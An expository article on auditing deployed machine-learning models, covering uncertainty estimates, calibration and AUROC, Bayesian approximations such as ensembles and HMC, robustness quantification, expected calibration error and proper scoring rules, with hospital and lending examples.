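# Uncertainty estimates and feature attributions as checks on deployed machine-learning models

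## What a check on a deployed model has to do

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to past examples and then applies to new cases. Hospitals use such models to predict which patients will get worse, and lenders use them to predict who will repay. Before release, developers measure a model's accuracy on cases whose outcomes they already know. After release, the outcomes of new cases arrive late, for only some cases, or never, but someone still has to decide each day whether to act on the model's output. An audit is a check of a model's predictions or behaviour by someone who may not have built the model and may not know the correct answers.

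Without the correct answers, an auditor has to rely on evidence from the model itself, and two kinds are widely used. An uncertainty estimate is a number for how likely a particular prediction is to be wrong. A feature attribution gives each input a score for how much it contributed to the prediction. For images, software usually displays these scores as a heat map.

A model can be accurate and still base its predictions on the wrong evidence. For example, it may classify nearly every X-ray correctly because it relies on a hospital's mark in the corner of the film. Another model may use every measurement a doctor would want and still do little better than chance, because those measurements do not determine the outcome. *Monitoring and explainability of models in production* (Klaise, Van Looveren and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats checking a model's errors and checking the basis for its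 predictions as separate jobs that need separate software.

### A ward model whose errors surface late

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical prediction systems for 18 to 24 months after a large healthcare organisation deployed them. System A (Kopanitsa withholds the product names) estimates the risk that an inpatient will move to intensive care within 24 hours. It uses vital signs, recent laboratory results, medication and test orders, and nursing documentation. The ward team reviews a list of patients whose risk passes a threshold. The outcome occurs in about 9% of cases, and the hospital learns of it 24 to 72 hours later. System B estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the hospital learns of that outcome 3 to 14 days later.

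Patient records can't always show whether an alert was wrong. If an alert leads a doctor to treat a patient early and the patient stays on the ward, the record shows a false alarm, though the alert may have been correct. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect with a model whose true performance stayed constant. When its alerts raised the probability of treatment by 0.16, the observed share of adverse outcomes caught was off by about 40% in relative terms, and the observed share of alerts that were right by about 65%. The model's recorded performance looked worse as its alerts became more effective. Only the figure for patients without an alert stayed accurate, assuming the model changes care through its alerts alone. The study offers a correction from causal inference, but it requires that no unrecorded factor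 affects both treatment and outcome, which nobody can test.

So a hospital that only waits for outcomes gets assessments of its model that are late and partly wrong. This leaves a role for checks that work at the moment of prediction.

### What the numbers mean

A model's predictive distribution is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible outcomes for one input. For a given patient, System A might assign 30% to a transfer and 70% to no transfer. If these probabilities are sound, a doctor who reads them as "no transfer" will be wrong three times in ten, so the distribution already contains an estimate of error.

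That 30% can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, as when two patients with identical charts fare differently. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, as when a patient has a rare disorder that hardly appears in the training records. The distinction matters in practice because more data should reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

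The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, however, depends on what one measures. A coin toss looks random until someone records the physical state of the coin, as *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out, and *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring an extra feature can reduce uncertainty that had looked irreducible. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that more data of the same kind can fail to reduce epistemic uncertainty. In its construction, a single yes-or-no fact settles the outcome, but no data from the deployment population reveal that fact. The uncertainty is wholly epistemic and stays at one bit however much of that data accumulates, but one observation of a different kind removes it. Similarly, a lender who turns away every applicant of some type cannot learn from ten more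 years of loan records whether those applicants would have repaid. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds enough contradiction in the usual split to propose a replacement. The two terms remain useful, but an "epistemic" label on a dashboard does not guarantee that more of the same data will help.

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. If System A is calibrated, a fifth of the patients it gives a 20% risk will go to intensive care. Discrimination is how well a score separates right predictions from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly drawn right prediction has a higher confidence score than a randomly drawn wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and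 1 is perfect. Hospital studies mostly use the AUROC to measure how well a model separates patients who deteriorate from patients who do not. A high AUROC in such a study does not by itself show that anyone can tell the model's right predictions from its wrong ones.

A model's calibration and discrimination can decline at different rates after deployment, as they did in System A. Its AUROC for patients was 0.82 before deployment and 0.81 in the first six months after it, while its calibration slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88. The slope comes from a regression of actual outcomes on the model's predictions, and it falls below 1 when the high predicted risks are too high and the low ones too low. Later the AUROC fell to 0.78 and the slope to 0.71. The model still ranked patients tolerably well, but its percentages had become less accurate, and because the ward acts on a fixed threshold, this could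 change which patients were on the list. System D, which works from scans, lost more of its discrimination (0.86 to 0.79) and less of its calibration. These figures come from one author's account of one organisation, so they don't establish general rates of decay.

Nobody had altered these models, but the data reaching them had changed. A difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it receives in use is called a distribution shift. In System A, the falling calibration slope was strongly associated with missing inputs (standardised coefficient −0.42) and late data (−0.35), but had almost no association with patient demographics (−0.05). When the model ran, vital signs had not yet been recorded or laboratory values were still pending. Kopanitsa presents these coefficients as associations, not causes.

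A spurious feature is an input that predicts the label in the training data but should not influence the decision. Kopanitsa recounts the well-known case of a pneumonia detector that Zech and colleagues examined. The detector had picked up traces of the hospital where the X-ray was taken. It performed strongly in internal tests, but its performance varied widely between hospitals. An uncertainty estimate may not reveal this problem, because the trace does predict the label within the original hospital.

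Ward models have a milder form of this problem. A sepsis score that uses antibiotic orders may be right because a doctor already suspects sepsis, in which case the alert adds no information. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports a test of this for the second version of a model from Epic, a large vendor of electronic health records. Across four sites, the AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92. When the evaluation accounted for signs that clinicians had already recognised sepsis (antibiotics, lactate tests, cultures), the AUROC fell only to 0.80 to 0.90, which suggests that the score did not merely reflect doctors' existing suspicions. This comparison gave some evidence about what the score depends on without using an attribution method.

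### The arithmetic of a useful alarm

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its uncertainty is low and passes the other cases to a person. The answer rate is the share of cases it answers. Rabanser and Papernot's *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) defines selective prediction using a classifier *h* that makes the prediction and a function *g* that scores confidence in it. The system outputs *h*(*x*) if *g*(*x*) reaches a threshold τ and outputs nothing otherwise. On a ward, a nurse would assess the patients for whom the system outputs nothing.

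Suppose a model makes 10,000 predictions and 500 are wrong. Staff can review 1,000, so the system flags the 1,000 most uncertain, and 300 of the errors are among them.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Accepted | 200 | 8,800 | 9,000 |
| All | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Thirty percent of the flags, or 300, are real errors. Random flagging would have found 50, so the score does six times better than chance. The 9,000 accepted predictions still contain 200 errors, a rate of 2.2%, compared with 5% without a check. A perfect ordering would have put all 500 errors among the flags. Rabanser and Papernot give the general formula for this ceiling: for a model with overall accuracy *a* and an answer rate *c*, the best possible accuracy on the accepted cases is 1 when *c* ≤ *a*, and *a*/*c* when *c* is larger. Here *a* is 0.95 and *c* is 0.9, so the ceiling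 is 100%, and the actual accuracy on the accepted cases is 97.8%.

At five minutes each, reviewing the 1,000 flags takes about 83 hours, or roughly 17 minutes for each error found. A hospital might gladly spend that time to find missed deteriorations but not billing-code errors. The table also counts every flagged error as caught, although the reviewer may still get the case wrong.

The share of flags that mark real errors, 30% here, depends heavily on how often the model errs, and it falls as the model becomes more accurate. Suppose a better model makes only 100 errors in 10,000 predictions, and the score still flags 60% of errors and the same fraction of correct predictions (700 of 9,500). The score then flags 60 errors and about 730 correct predictions, so fewer than 8% of its flags mark real errors.

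Hospital wards already work with figures like these. Their alarms flag patients rather than predictions, but the arithmetic is the same. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, compared six deterioration scores on 362,926 admissions at seven hospital campuses. At a threshold that caught roughly half of the deteriorations, 6% to 17% of positive scores were correct. A stricter threshold raised that range to 15–23% but caught fewer deteriorations.

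How accurate a model's alerts look depends on the time window and on whether one counts observations or patients. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers 145,885 emergency department visits in 2023, with an alert from the model's first version in 7,183 of them. Sepsis occurred in 2,253 of the visits with an alert, so 31% of the alerts look correct. Within a six-hour window the figure is 7.6%, and the median warning time was zero minutes. In the comparison by Edelson and colleagues, the best score, eCART, was above its moderate threshold in 3.3% of observations but at some point in 20.3% of admissions, because each patient has many observations. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Epic's second version issues a new score every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day for one patient, and each score could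 raise a false alarm.

Calibration alone guarantees none of this. If every one of the 10,000 predictions is given a confidence of 95%, the score is perfectly calibrated, because exactly 95% of them are right. But any threshold then flags all 10,000 or none, and the AUROC is 0.5. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, gives the general case, in which a predictor that ignores its input and always outputs the overall frequencies satisfies the definition of calibration just as the true probabilities do. On the ward, that means telling every patient's doctor "9%". The point goes back to DeGroot and Fienberg in 1983. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that a constant forecast at the base rate gets an equal or lower calibration error on the known measures, so a vendor who reports calibration error alone could win with a score that doesn't distinguish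 one case from another.

Recalibration also does little to improve the alarm when the review budget is fixed. The common methods rescale the scores but mostly preserve their order, and with a budget of 1,000 reviews, only the order determines which cases get reviewed. Rabanser and Papernot find that such recalibration rarely helps selective prediction for this reason. With a fixed threshold, as in System A, recalibration can matter a good deal because it changes how many cases pass the threshold.

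### When a check counts as reliable

A check is reliable if someone has shown that it catches the errors that matter, in the population where it is used, at a tolerable false-alarm rate.

Each part of that standard rules out a common kind of evidence. A model that predicted "no transfer" for every patient of System A would be right about 91% of the time but would miss every patient it exists to find, and a count that treats all errors alike would not show this. Performance can also differ between populations. In the study by Edelson and colleagues, the Epic Deterioration Index had an AUROC of 0.856 at one campus and 0.727 at another in the same health system. The tolerable rate of false alarms depends on who must respond to them, and the people who use these checks are in quite different positions.

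The developer has the most to work with: the model's internals, the training data and a test set with answers. A developer can also run a silent trial, which *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes as a period when the model makes live predictions that staff do not see. Because nobody acts on the hidden scores, they do not affect the outcomes, which avoids the distortion that Ansari and colleagues simulate. Silent trials tend to reveal problems that retrospective tests miss. *DEPLOYR* reports that 12 laboratory-test models generally had a live AUROC several percentage points below the retrospective one, perhaps partly because some data that seemed available in the archive were not available in time on the ward.

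The doctor or nurse making a decision has one patient to consider and little time, so an average over 10,000 cases is not much help. They will also stop paying attention to a check that interrupts them too often. Edelson and colleagues warn that staff are likely to ignore scores with many false alarms, and Joshi, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, link false positives from NEWS2, a standard British score, to alert fatigue. *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* suggests that a warning is useful when the diagnosis or outlook is uncertain and a delay would cause harm. An alert about a patient who everyone already knows is deteriorating meets neither condition, even if it is accurate.

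An outside auditor assesses the whole system, often only by sending inputs and reading outputs, and cannot assume that the operator is honest. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, shows that an operator can deliberately lower a model's confidence for a chosen group while overall performance stays high. A lender that did this could repeatedly send loan applicants from that group to manual review and give caution as the reason. Calibration, which did not help find errors, does help here. If predictions made with 60% confidence are right 95% of the time, somebody may have lowered the confidence on purpose. Rabanser's defence combines this check with a cryptographic proof that the audited confidence values came from the deployed model. The auditor still needs cases with known answers, including some from the group that the operator singled out.

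## How a posterior over models becomes an uncertainty estimate

An ordinary neural network produces a confidence score from one setting of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Other settings might fit the same training records equally well but predict a different risk for an unusual patient. Bayesian methods keep many plausible settings and use the differences between their predictions to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

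### From Bayes' rule to a prediction

Bayesian inference starts with a prior *p*(*w*), a probability distribution over the parameters *w* before any data arrive. The likelihood *p*(*D* | *w*) is the probability of the training data *D* under a particular setting of the parameters. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over parameters after the data have arrived:

*p*(*w* | *D*) = *p*(*D* | *w*) *p*(*w*) / *p*(*D*)

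To predict the outcome *y* for a new input *x*, one averages the predictions of all settings and weights each by its posterior probability:

*p*(*y* | *x*, *D*) = ∫ *p*(*y* | *x*, *w*) *p*(*w* | *D*) d*w*

Suppose a lender has records of ten applicants of one type, eight of whom repaid, and initially treats every repayment rate as equally likely. The posterior for the repayment rate then has a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.12. With 800 repayments from 1,000 applicants, the mean is 0.80 and the standard deviation is 0.013. This model has only one parameter, so the lender can compute both posteriors exactly.

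A neural network can have millions of parameters, and its output depends on them in a complicated way. The denominator *p*(*D*) is itself an integral over every possible setting, and *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) identifies it as the main obstacle. Trying ten values for each of a million parameters would take 10^1,000,000 evaluations. Practical methods therefore replace the integral with an average over *M* settings, often between 5 and 50. The methods differ in how they obtain those settings.

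### Four approximations and their costs

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, usually a Gaussian (a bell curve). *Bayesian Deep Learning for Partial Differential Equation Parameter Discovery* (2021) describes how an optimiser fits the Gaussian by minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the Gaussian is from the posterior. The user then draws parameter settings from the Gaussian and averages their predictions. The computation is close to that of ordinary training. The common "mean-field" version stores a mean and a variance for each parameter, so it assumes that the parameters vary independently and that the posterior has a single peak.

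Monte Carlo dropout needs no extra training if the network already uses dropout, which switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting. Developers normally disable dropout when they put the network to use, but here they leave it on, run the same input through the network many times and average the results. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, switched off half the hidden units at random on each of 30 passes, and found that 10 passes gave the same results. The computation needed for each prediction grows in proportion to the number of passes. The method also assumes that switching off random units is a fair substitute for drawing from the posterior, although the developer chooses the dropout rate, which affects the spread of the results.

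The Laplace approximation starts from a trained network. It treats the trained parameters as the peak of the posterior, measures how sharply the posterior curves there, and fits a Gaussian with the same curvature, so a sharper peak gives a narrower Gaussian. This Gaussian describes the posterior only around that one peak. The full curvature matrix has an entry for every pair of parameters, or 10^12 entries for a million parameters, so large networks require a cruder version of the matrix.

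A deep ensemble is several networks trained separately from different random starting points. Its prediction is the average of theirs. The computation needed for training grows in proportion to the number of members, so most ensembles have only five to ten (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022, *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*). Rabanser offers a substitute that needs less computation and compares checkpoints saved during one training run, though these all come from a single path through parameter space.

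The members of a standard ensemble also train on the same data, so their disagreement shows how much the result depends on the random start, but not how much it would change with a different sample of patients. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, give this as one reason epistemic estimates are incomplete, since each method captures only some sources of variation. Training each member on a random resample of the records would capture some of the missing variation.

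### What an expensive posterior looks like

Researchers usually judge these methods by how well they predict, which does not show how well they approximate the posterior. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) tested the approximations directly with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). HMC simulates a particle sliding over a surface defined by the posterior and records its position at intervals. Given enough time, the recorded positions become samples from the true posterior. HMC requires the posterior only up to a constant factor, so *p*(*D*) does not have to be computed.

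The team ran three HMC chains for a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and kept 720 samples. This used 512 of Google's specialised processors and as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. That is impractical for a hospital model, but the results provide a reference for methods that need less computation.

In a two-dimensional slice through the posterior, samples from a single chain fell on what looked like three separate peaks. A chain is very unlikely to jump between isolated peaks, so these probably connect through other dimensions. One Gaussian cannot represent such a shape, which is a limitation of both variational inference and the Laplace approximation. The table compares the methods that need less computation with HMC on the CIFAR-10 test images.

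| Method | Accuracy | Same top class as HMC | Average distance from HMC's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC (one chain against the other two) | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC, best version | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |

Deep ensembles, which many researchers had regarded as a non-Bayesian alternative, came closer to the HMC reference than standard variational inference did. Stochastic-gradient HMC, which uses small batches of data to save computation, came closer still. The comparison did not include Monte Carlo dropout or the Laplace approximation, and no diagnostic can prove that the HMC samples cover the whole posterior.

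A closer match to the posterior did not always produce better probabilities. HMC's confidence tended to be too low, and both the ensemble and variational inference were better calibrated. On artificially corrupted images, HMC's accuracy was 71%, against 77% for the ensemble. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a model's percentages are sound because the vendor calls the method Bayesian, or even because there is evidence of careful sampling.

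### Splitting uncertainty into noise and disagreement

After a method produces several predictions for one input, a standard formula divides their uncertainty into two parts. The formula uses entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is: *H*(*p*) = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0.

Let *p*₁, …, *p*ₘ be the members' predictive distributions and *p̄* their average. The KL divergence of member *i* from the average is Σ *p*ᵢ(*y*) log₂ [*p*ᵢ(*y*) / *p̄*(*y*)]. Splitting the logarithm gives −*H*(*p*ᵢ) − Σ *p*ᵢ(*y*) log₂ *p̄*(*y*). Averaged over the members, the second term becomes *H*(*p̄*), so that

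*H*(*p̄*) = average of *H*(*p*ᵢ) + average divergence of *p*ᵢ from *p̄*

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right, the expected entropy, is the average uncertainty within each member's prediction. The second term, the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of member, measures how much the members disagree. It is zero only when all members give the same distribution.

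In an ensemble of two models, one might give a patient a 0.9 probability of intensive care and the other 0.1. The average is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each model's entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, which leaves about 0.53 bits of disagreement. If both models give 0.5, the total is still 1 bit, but the expected entropy is also 1 bit, so the disagreement is zero. A doctor who sees only the averaged probability sees 50% in both cases.

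Researchers commonly label the expected entropy aleatoric and the mutual information epistemic. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the reasoning. Fixing one hypothesis about the world removes all epistemic uncertainty, so the entropy of that hypothesis's prediction must be aleatoric. Because nobody knows which hypothesis is correct, the expected entropy averages this quantity over the posterior.

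Wimmer and colleagues accept the mathematics but dispute that the two terms measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They consider a learner that has no data about a yes-or-no outcome and treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. All of its uncertainty should be epistemic, but the formula gives 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and only 0.28 of epistemic. The epistemic term, mutual information, reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the learner gives even odds to just two hypotheses, that "yes" is certain and that "no" is certain, even though such a learner has already ruled out a random outcome. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses better than it measures ignorance.

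Their second objection is that the aleatoric part is only the learner's current estimate of the randomness in the outcome. True randomness does not change when the training set grows, but in their CIFAR-10 experiments the aleatoric estimate started high and fell as they added data. The split also depended on the method. When they trained classifiers on rectangles and tested them on irregular polygons, the Laplace approximation assigned nearly all of the added uncertainty to the epistemic part, while the deep ensemble raised both parts. Later studies that Jiménez and colleagues cite found the two estimates highly correlated, which makes it harder to claim that they measure different things.

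Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, defends mutual information as the amount by which further data could be expected to reduce predictive uncertainty. Researchers have long used it this way to choose which new cases to label, and Kirsch cites evidence that it performs well there. This interpretation also explains the 0.28 bits, since learning the coin's exact bias would reduce uncertainty about the next toss by that amount on average, leaving 0.72 bits. The figure correctly measures the value of that information, but it is misleading when a dashboard presents it as a measure of how little the model has learned. An auditor can more safely read mutual information as disagreement among the sampled models. High disagreement is a reason for review, but low disagreement may only mean that the models share a mistake.

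### A posterior assumes that its model is right

Every probability in Bayes' rule is conditional on the chosen family of models, so the posterior divides belief among the members of that family and gives no probability to all of them being wrong. When all of them are wrong, statisticians call the family misspecified. Wimmer and colleagues remark that studies of uncertainty often leave out misspecification because it is hard to treat formally.

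Suppose an outcome follows the curve *y* = *x*², with random noise of standard deviation 0.1, and *x* is spread evenly between −1 and 1. An analyst fits a straight line and estimates the noise from the data. The best-fitting line is flat, at a height of one third. At *x* = 0 the true average is 0, so the line is too high by one third.

As the number of observations grows from 100 to 10,000, the posterior standard deviation of the line's height at *x* = 0 falls from about 0.03 to about 0.003. The posterior is concentrating around the best available line, as expected from the theory. But the error stays at 0.33, which is about 11 posterior standard deviations with 100 observations and more than 100 with 10,000. Computing the posterior exactly would not reduce this error, because the model family contains only straight lines.

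The missing curvature inflates the analyst's noise estimate to about 0.31, three times the true value, because the estimate includes the model's systematic error as well as the randomness in the outcome. The resulting 95% prediction interval runs from about −0.28 to 0.95. It contains roughly 96% of all outcomes, so it would pass an overall check, but it contains only about 30% of those at *x* = 1. A plot of errors against *x* would reveal the problem, but it requires known outcomes.

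Jiménez and colleagues show the same effect in a deep ensemble. They generated data from a function that oscillates rapidly in a region where the noise is almost zero. The networks had not yet learned the function there, and the ensemble's estimates were high for aleatoric uncertainty and low for epistemic uncertainty, the reverse of the correct result. A large network can in principle approximate almost any function, so it avoids the straight line's problem. But developers constrain networks during training to prevent overfitting, and with finite data those constraints can pull every member towards the same wrong answer. Expected error consists of noise, bias and variance, and an ensemble's spread reflects only the variance.

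*Can we trust our models?* (2026) replies that this rules out a global guarantee but not a local one. It argues that predictions can be trusted locally if the model is "epistemically calibrated", and proves that the spread of such a model cannot encode bias. To rely on this argument, an auditor would need separate evidence that the model is epistemically calibrated, because the width of the posterior does not show that.

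### Larger models can report less uncertainty

In theory, epistemic uncertainty should fall with more training data and rise with more parameters, because a larger model can fit the same data in more ways. Fellaji and Pennerath tested both expectations with ensembles of ten networks and with Monte Carlo dropout. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, epistemic uncertainty fell with more data, as expected, but it also fell as the networks became wider. On CIFAR-10, it dropped for large networks trained on little data, where it should have been highest. Accuracy did not drop for the larger networks, so poor fitting does not explain the result.

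The drop affected a practical use of the score, detecting unfamiliar inputs. Epistemic uncertainty should be higher for such inputs, so Fellaji and Pennerath tested whether it could separate CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of house numbers. It separated them well for large networks with plenty of data. For large networks with little data, the AUROC fell below 0.5, meaning the unfamiliar pictures tended to get lower uncertainty than the familiar ones. The same happened for small networks with a lot of data, a result they could not explain.

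Kirsch suggests a mechanism based on several ensembles, each of which averages its own members. As the ensembles grow, their averages approach the same limit, so the disagreement between them goes to zero. Kirsch confirmed this by dividing 24 networks into groups of increasing size. A wide network may do something similar internally because its layers average over many units, so that an ensemble of wide networks behaves like an ensemble of ensembles. In support, Kirsch extracted ten different sub-networks from one wide network and recovered much of the disagreement of a full ensemble. The result is consistent with the mechanism but, as Kirsch says, does not prove it. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) also treats the cause as unknown. Its modified training loss restored the expected pattern, though only in simple networks.

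Uncertainty estimates can shrink without becoming worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. In Kirsch's MNIST experiment, epistemic uncertainty shrank as the networks widened, but it became slightly better at picking out unfamiliar images, a task that depends only on the order of the scores. The risk is greater when an organisation replaces a model with a larger one and keeps the same fixed threshold. The number of flags could fall sharply without any improvement in the predictions, so the organisation has to reset the threshold using cases with known outcomes.

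### How far a model can change before its prediction does

Robustness quantification measures how much someone could alter a model before a particular prediction changed, rather than estimating how wrong the model is. *Robustness and uncertainty* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2025) and *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) compare the two approaches on classifiers that assign a joint probability *P*(*c*, *f*) to each class *c* and set of features *f*.

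Their "global" measure mixes the model *P* with an arbitrary distribution *Q* to form (1 − ε)*P* + ε*Q*, and finds the smallest ε at which some *Q* can change the prediction. The most damaging *Q* puts all its weight on the runner-up class for the same features. If Δ is the gap between the joint probabilities of the top two classes, the prediction changes when (1 − ε)Δ = ε, so the robustness is Δ / (1 + Δ).

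Because Δ uses joint probabilities, the measure depends on how common the input is. Suppose a model chooses between two diagnoses and gives two patients the same one with 95% confidence. If the first patient's features occur in 10% of cases, Δ is 0.09 and the robustness is about 0.08. If the second patient's features occur in 0.1% of cases, the robustness is about 0.0009. A far smaller change in the model could therefore reverse the second diagnosis, even though the confidence is the same.

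The 2026 comparison used 14 small public datasets. For each score, it removed predictions from least to most reliable, recorded the accuracy of those that remained, and averaged this over all removal rates. The global measure was never the best in the standard setting. A "local" measure, which alters the model's internal parameters instead, was best on 6 datasets with a naive Bayes classifier and on 7 with a forest-type model. On the other 8 datasets with naive Bayes, the best score was always one of the six uncertainty measures, but none of them was best on more than three, which matters to a user who has to choose a score in advance. When the experimenters trained naive Bayes on only 50 cases and corrupted a fifth of the feature values, the local measure was best on 9 datasets.

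On German credit records, naive Bayes with local robustness scored 0.878, against 0.871 for the best uncertainty measure. On a set of heart scans it scored lower, at 0.892 to 0.951. In the 2025 study, no measure was best overall, but a weighted average of the two rankings was usually the best option or close to it. Detavernier and De Bock have so far tested only small classifiers with discrete features, and extending the local measure to image models is still a proposal. The local measure also has the same weakness as the posterior, because every altered model it covers keeps the original structure, just as changing the parameters of a straight line only produces other straight lines.

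## How uncertainty estimates are tested and what conformal prediction guarantees

An auditor who has cases with known outcomes can compare a model's probabilities with how often it was right, regardless of how those probabilities were produced. The result depends on which cases the auditor includes and how they group them, so two careful tests of the same model can disagree. Conformal prediction uses cases with known outcomes to set the width of prediction intervals for new cases. It guarantees how often those intervals will contain the true value, but only on average.

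### Calibration error and what changes it

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) draws reliability diagrams by dividing the confidence range from 0 to 1 into equal bins and sorting the predictions into them. For each bin, the diagram plots the share of predictions that were right against their average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model gives points on the diagonal, and an overconfident one gives points below it. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap between a point and the diagonal may come from only a few predictions.

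Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into one number. It averages the gaps and weights each bin *m* by its share of the *n* predictions:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *n*) × |accuracyₘ − average confidenceₘ|

Suppose a model makes 800 predictions with 95% confidence and gets 90% of them right, and makes 200 with 60% confidence and gets half of them right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 5 and 10 percentage points. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by its share of the predictions, so it is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 points. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap, 10 points.

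Guo and colleagues used 15 bins and found an ECE between 4% and 10% for most of their networks. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for an older five-layer design. The deeper network was more accurate, but its confidence had increased more than its accuracy.

The number of bins can greatly change the expected calibration error (ECE), because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel within a bin. For example, a model might make 1,000 predictions with 72% confidence, of which 82% are right, and 1,000 with 78% confidence, of which 68% are right. With 10 equal-width bins, all 2,000 fall between 0.7 and 0.8, where the average confidence and the accuracy are both 75%, so the ECE is zero. With 15 bins, a boundary at 0.733 separates the two groups and the ECE is 10%.

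Narrow bins hold fewer cases, so confidence and accuracy differ more by chance within each bin. ECE takes the absolute values of these differences, so they add up instead of cancelling, and even a perfectly calibrated model gets a positive ECE on a finite sample. If a perfectly calibrated ward model's risk predictions are spread evenly over 15 bins, its expected ECE is about 10% with 150 patients and about 1% with 15,000. An ECE of 8% on 150 patients therefore doesn't show that the model is miscalibrated.

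ECE depends just as much on the population chosen for the test. If predictions made with 80% confidence are right 90% of the time at one hospital and 70% of the time at another of equal size, the pooled ECE is zero, although the model is miscalibrated at both. ECE is also low when the population is easy to classify. On two of the datasets that Guo and colleagues used, house numbers and Reuters news articles, ECE was below 1%, but the networks made errors on only 2% to 3% of cases, so the ratio of ECE to error was similar to that on the harder datasets.

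*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) guards against some of these effects by repeating its comparisons with several variants of ECE and with two scores that don't use bins, the Brier score and the log score.

### Proper scoring rules

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Suppose the forecasts take only a few values, *p*ₖ, and the event occurs with frequency *o*ₖ among the *n*ₖ cases that receive forecast *p*ₖ. If *o* is the overall frequency, the score splits exactly into three terms:

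Brier = Σ (*n*ₖ/*n*)(*p*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² − Σ (*n*ₖ/*n*)(*o*ₖ − *o*)² + *o*(1 − *o*)

The first term measures miscalibration. The second, called resolution, measures how well the forecasts sort cases into groups with different outcomes. Higher resolution lowers the score. The last term depends only on the population, so no forecaster can change it.

Suppose 90 of 1,000 inpatients go to intensive care. A model gives 100 patients a risk of 60%, and 50 of them go. It gives the other 900 a risk of 5%, and 40 of them go. Its Brier score is 0.064, which is the miscalibration term (0.001) minus resolution (0.019) plus the population term (0.082). A forecast of 9% for everybody has no miscalibration and no resolution, so it scores 0.082. This constant forecast has a better ECE than the model (0% against 1.5%) but a worse Brier score, because it doesn't distinguish between patients. The population term also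 makes Brier scores from two hospitals hard to compare. If only 1% of patients went to intensive care, a constant forecast of 1% would score 0.01.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but reports *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

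Only (*p* − *q*)² depends on the report, and it is smallest when *p* = *q*. Absolute error lacks this property. Its expected value is *q* + *p*(1 − 2*q*), so a forecaster who believes the risk is 30% does best by reporting zero. Even under a proper score, a misreport can score better by luck in a single case, and an operator who cares about something other than the score may still misreport, for example by deliberately lowering confidence to turn applicants away.

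The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. It is also proper, because a misreport raises its expected value by the KL divergence of the reported distribution from the believed one, which is never negative. It differs from the Brier score mainly in that its penalty for confident errors has no upper limit. If a model gives an event a probability of 1% and the event happens, the log score is 4.6, using natural logarithms. At 0.01% it is 9.2, and at zero it is infinite. The Brier score rises only from 0.98 to 1 in the same cases.

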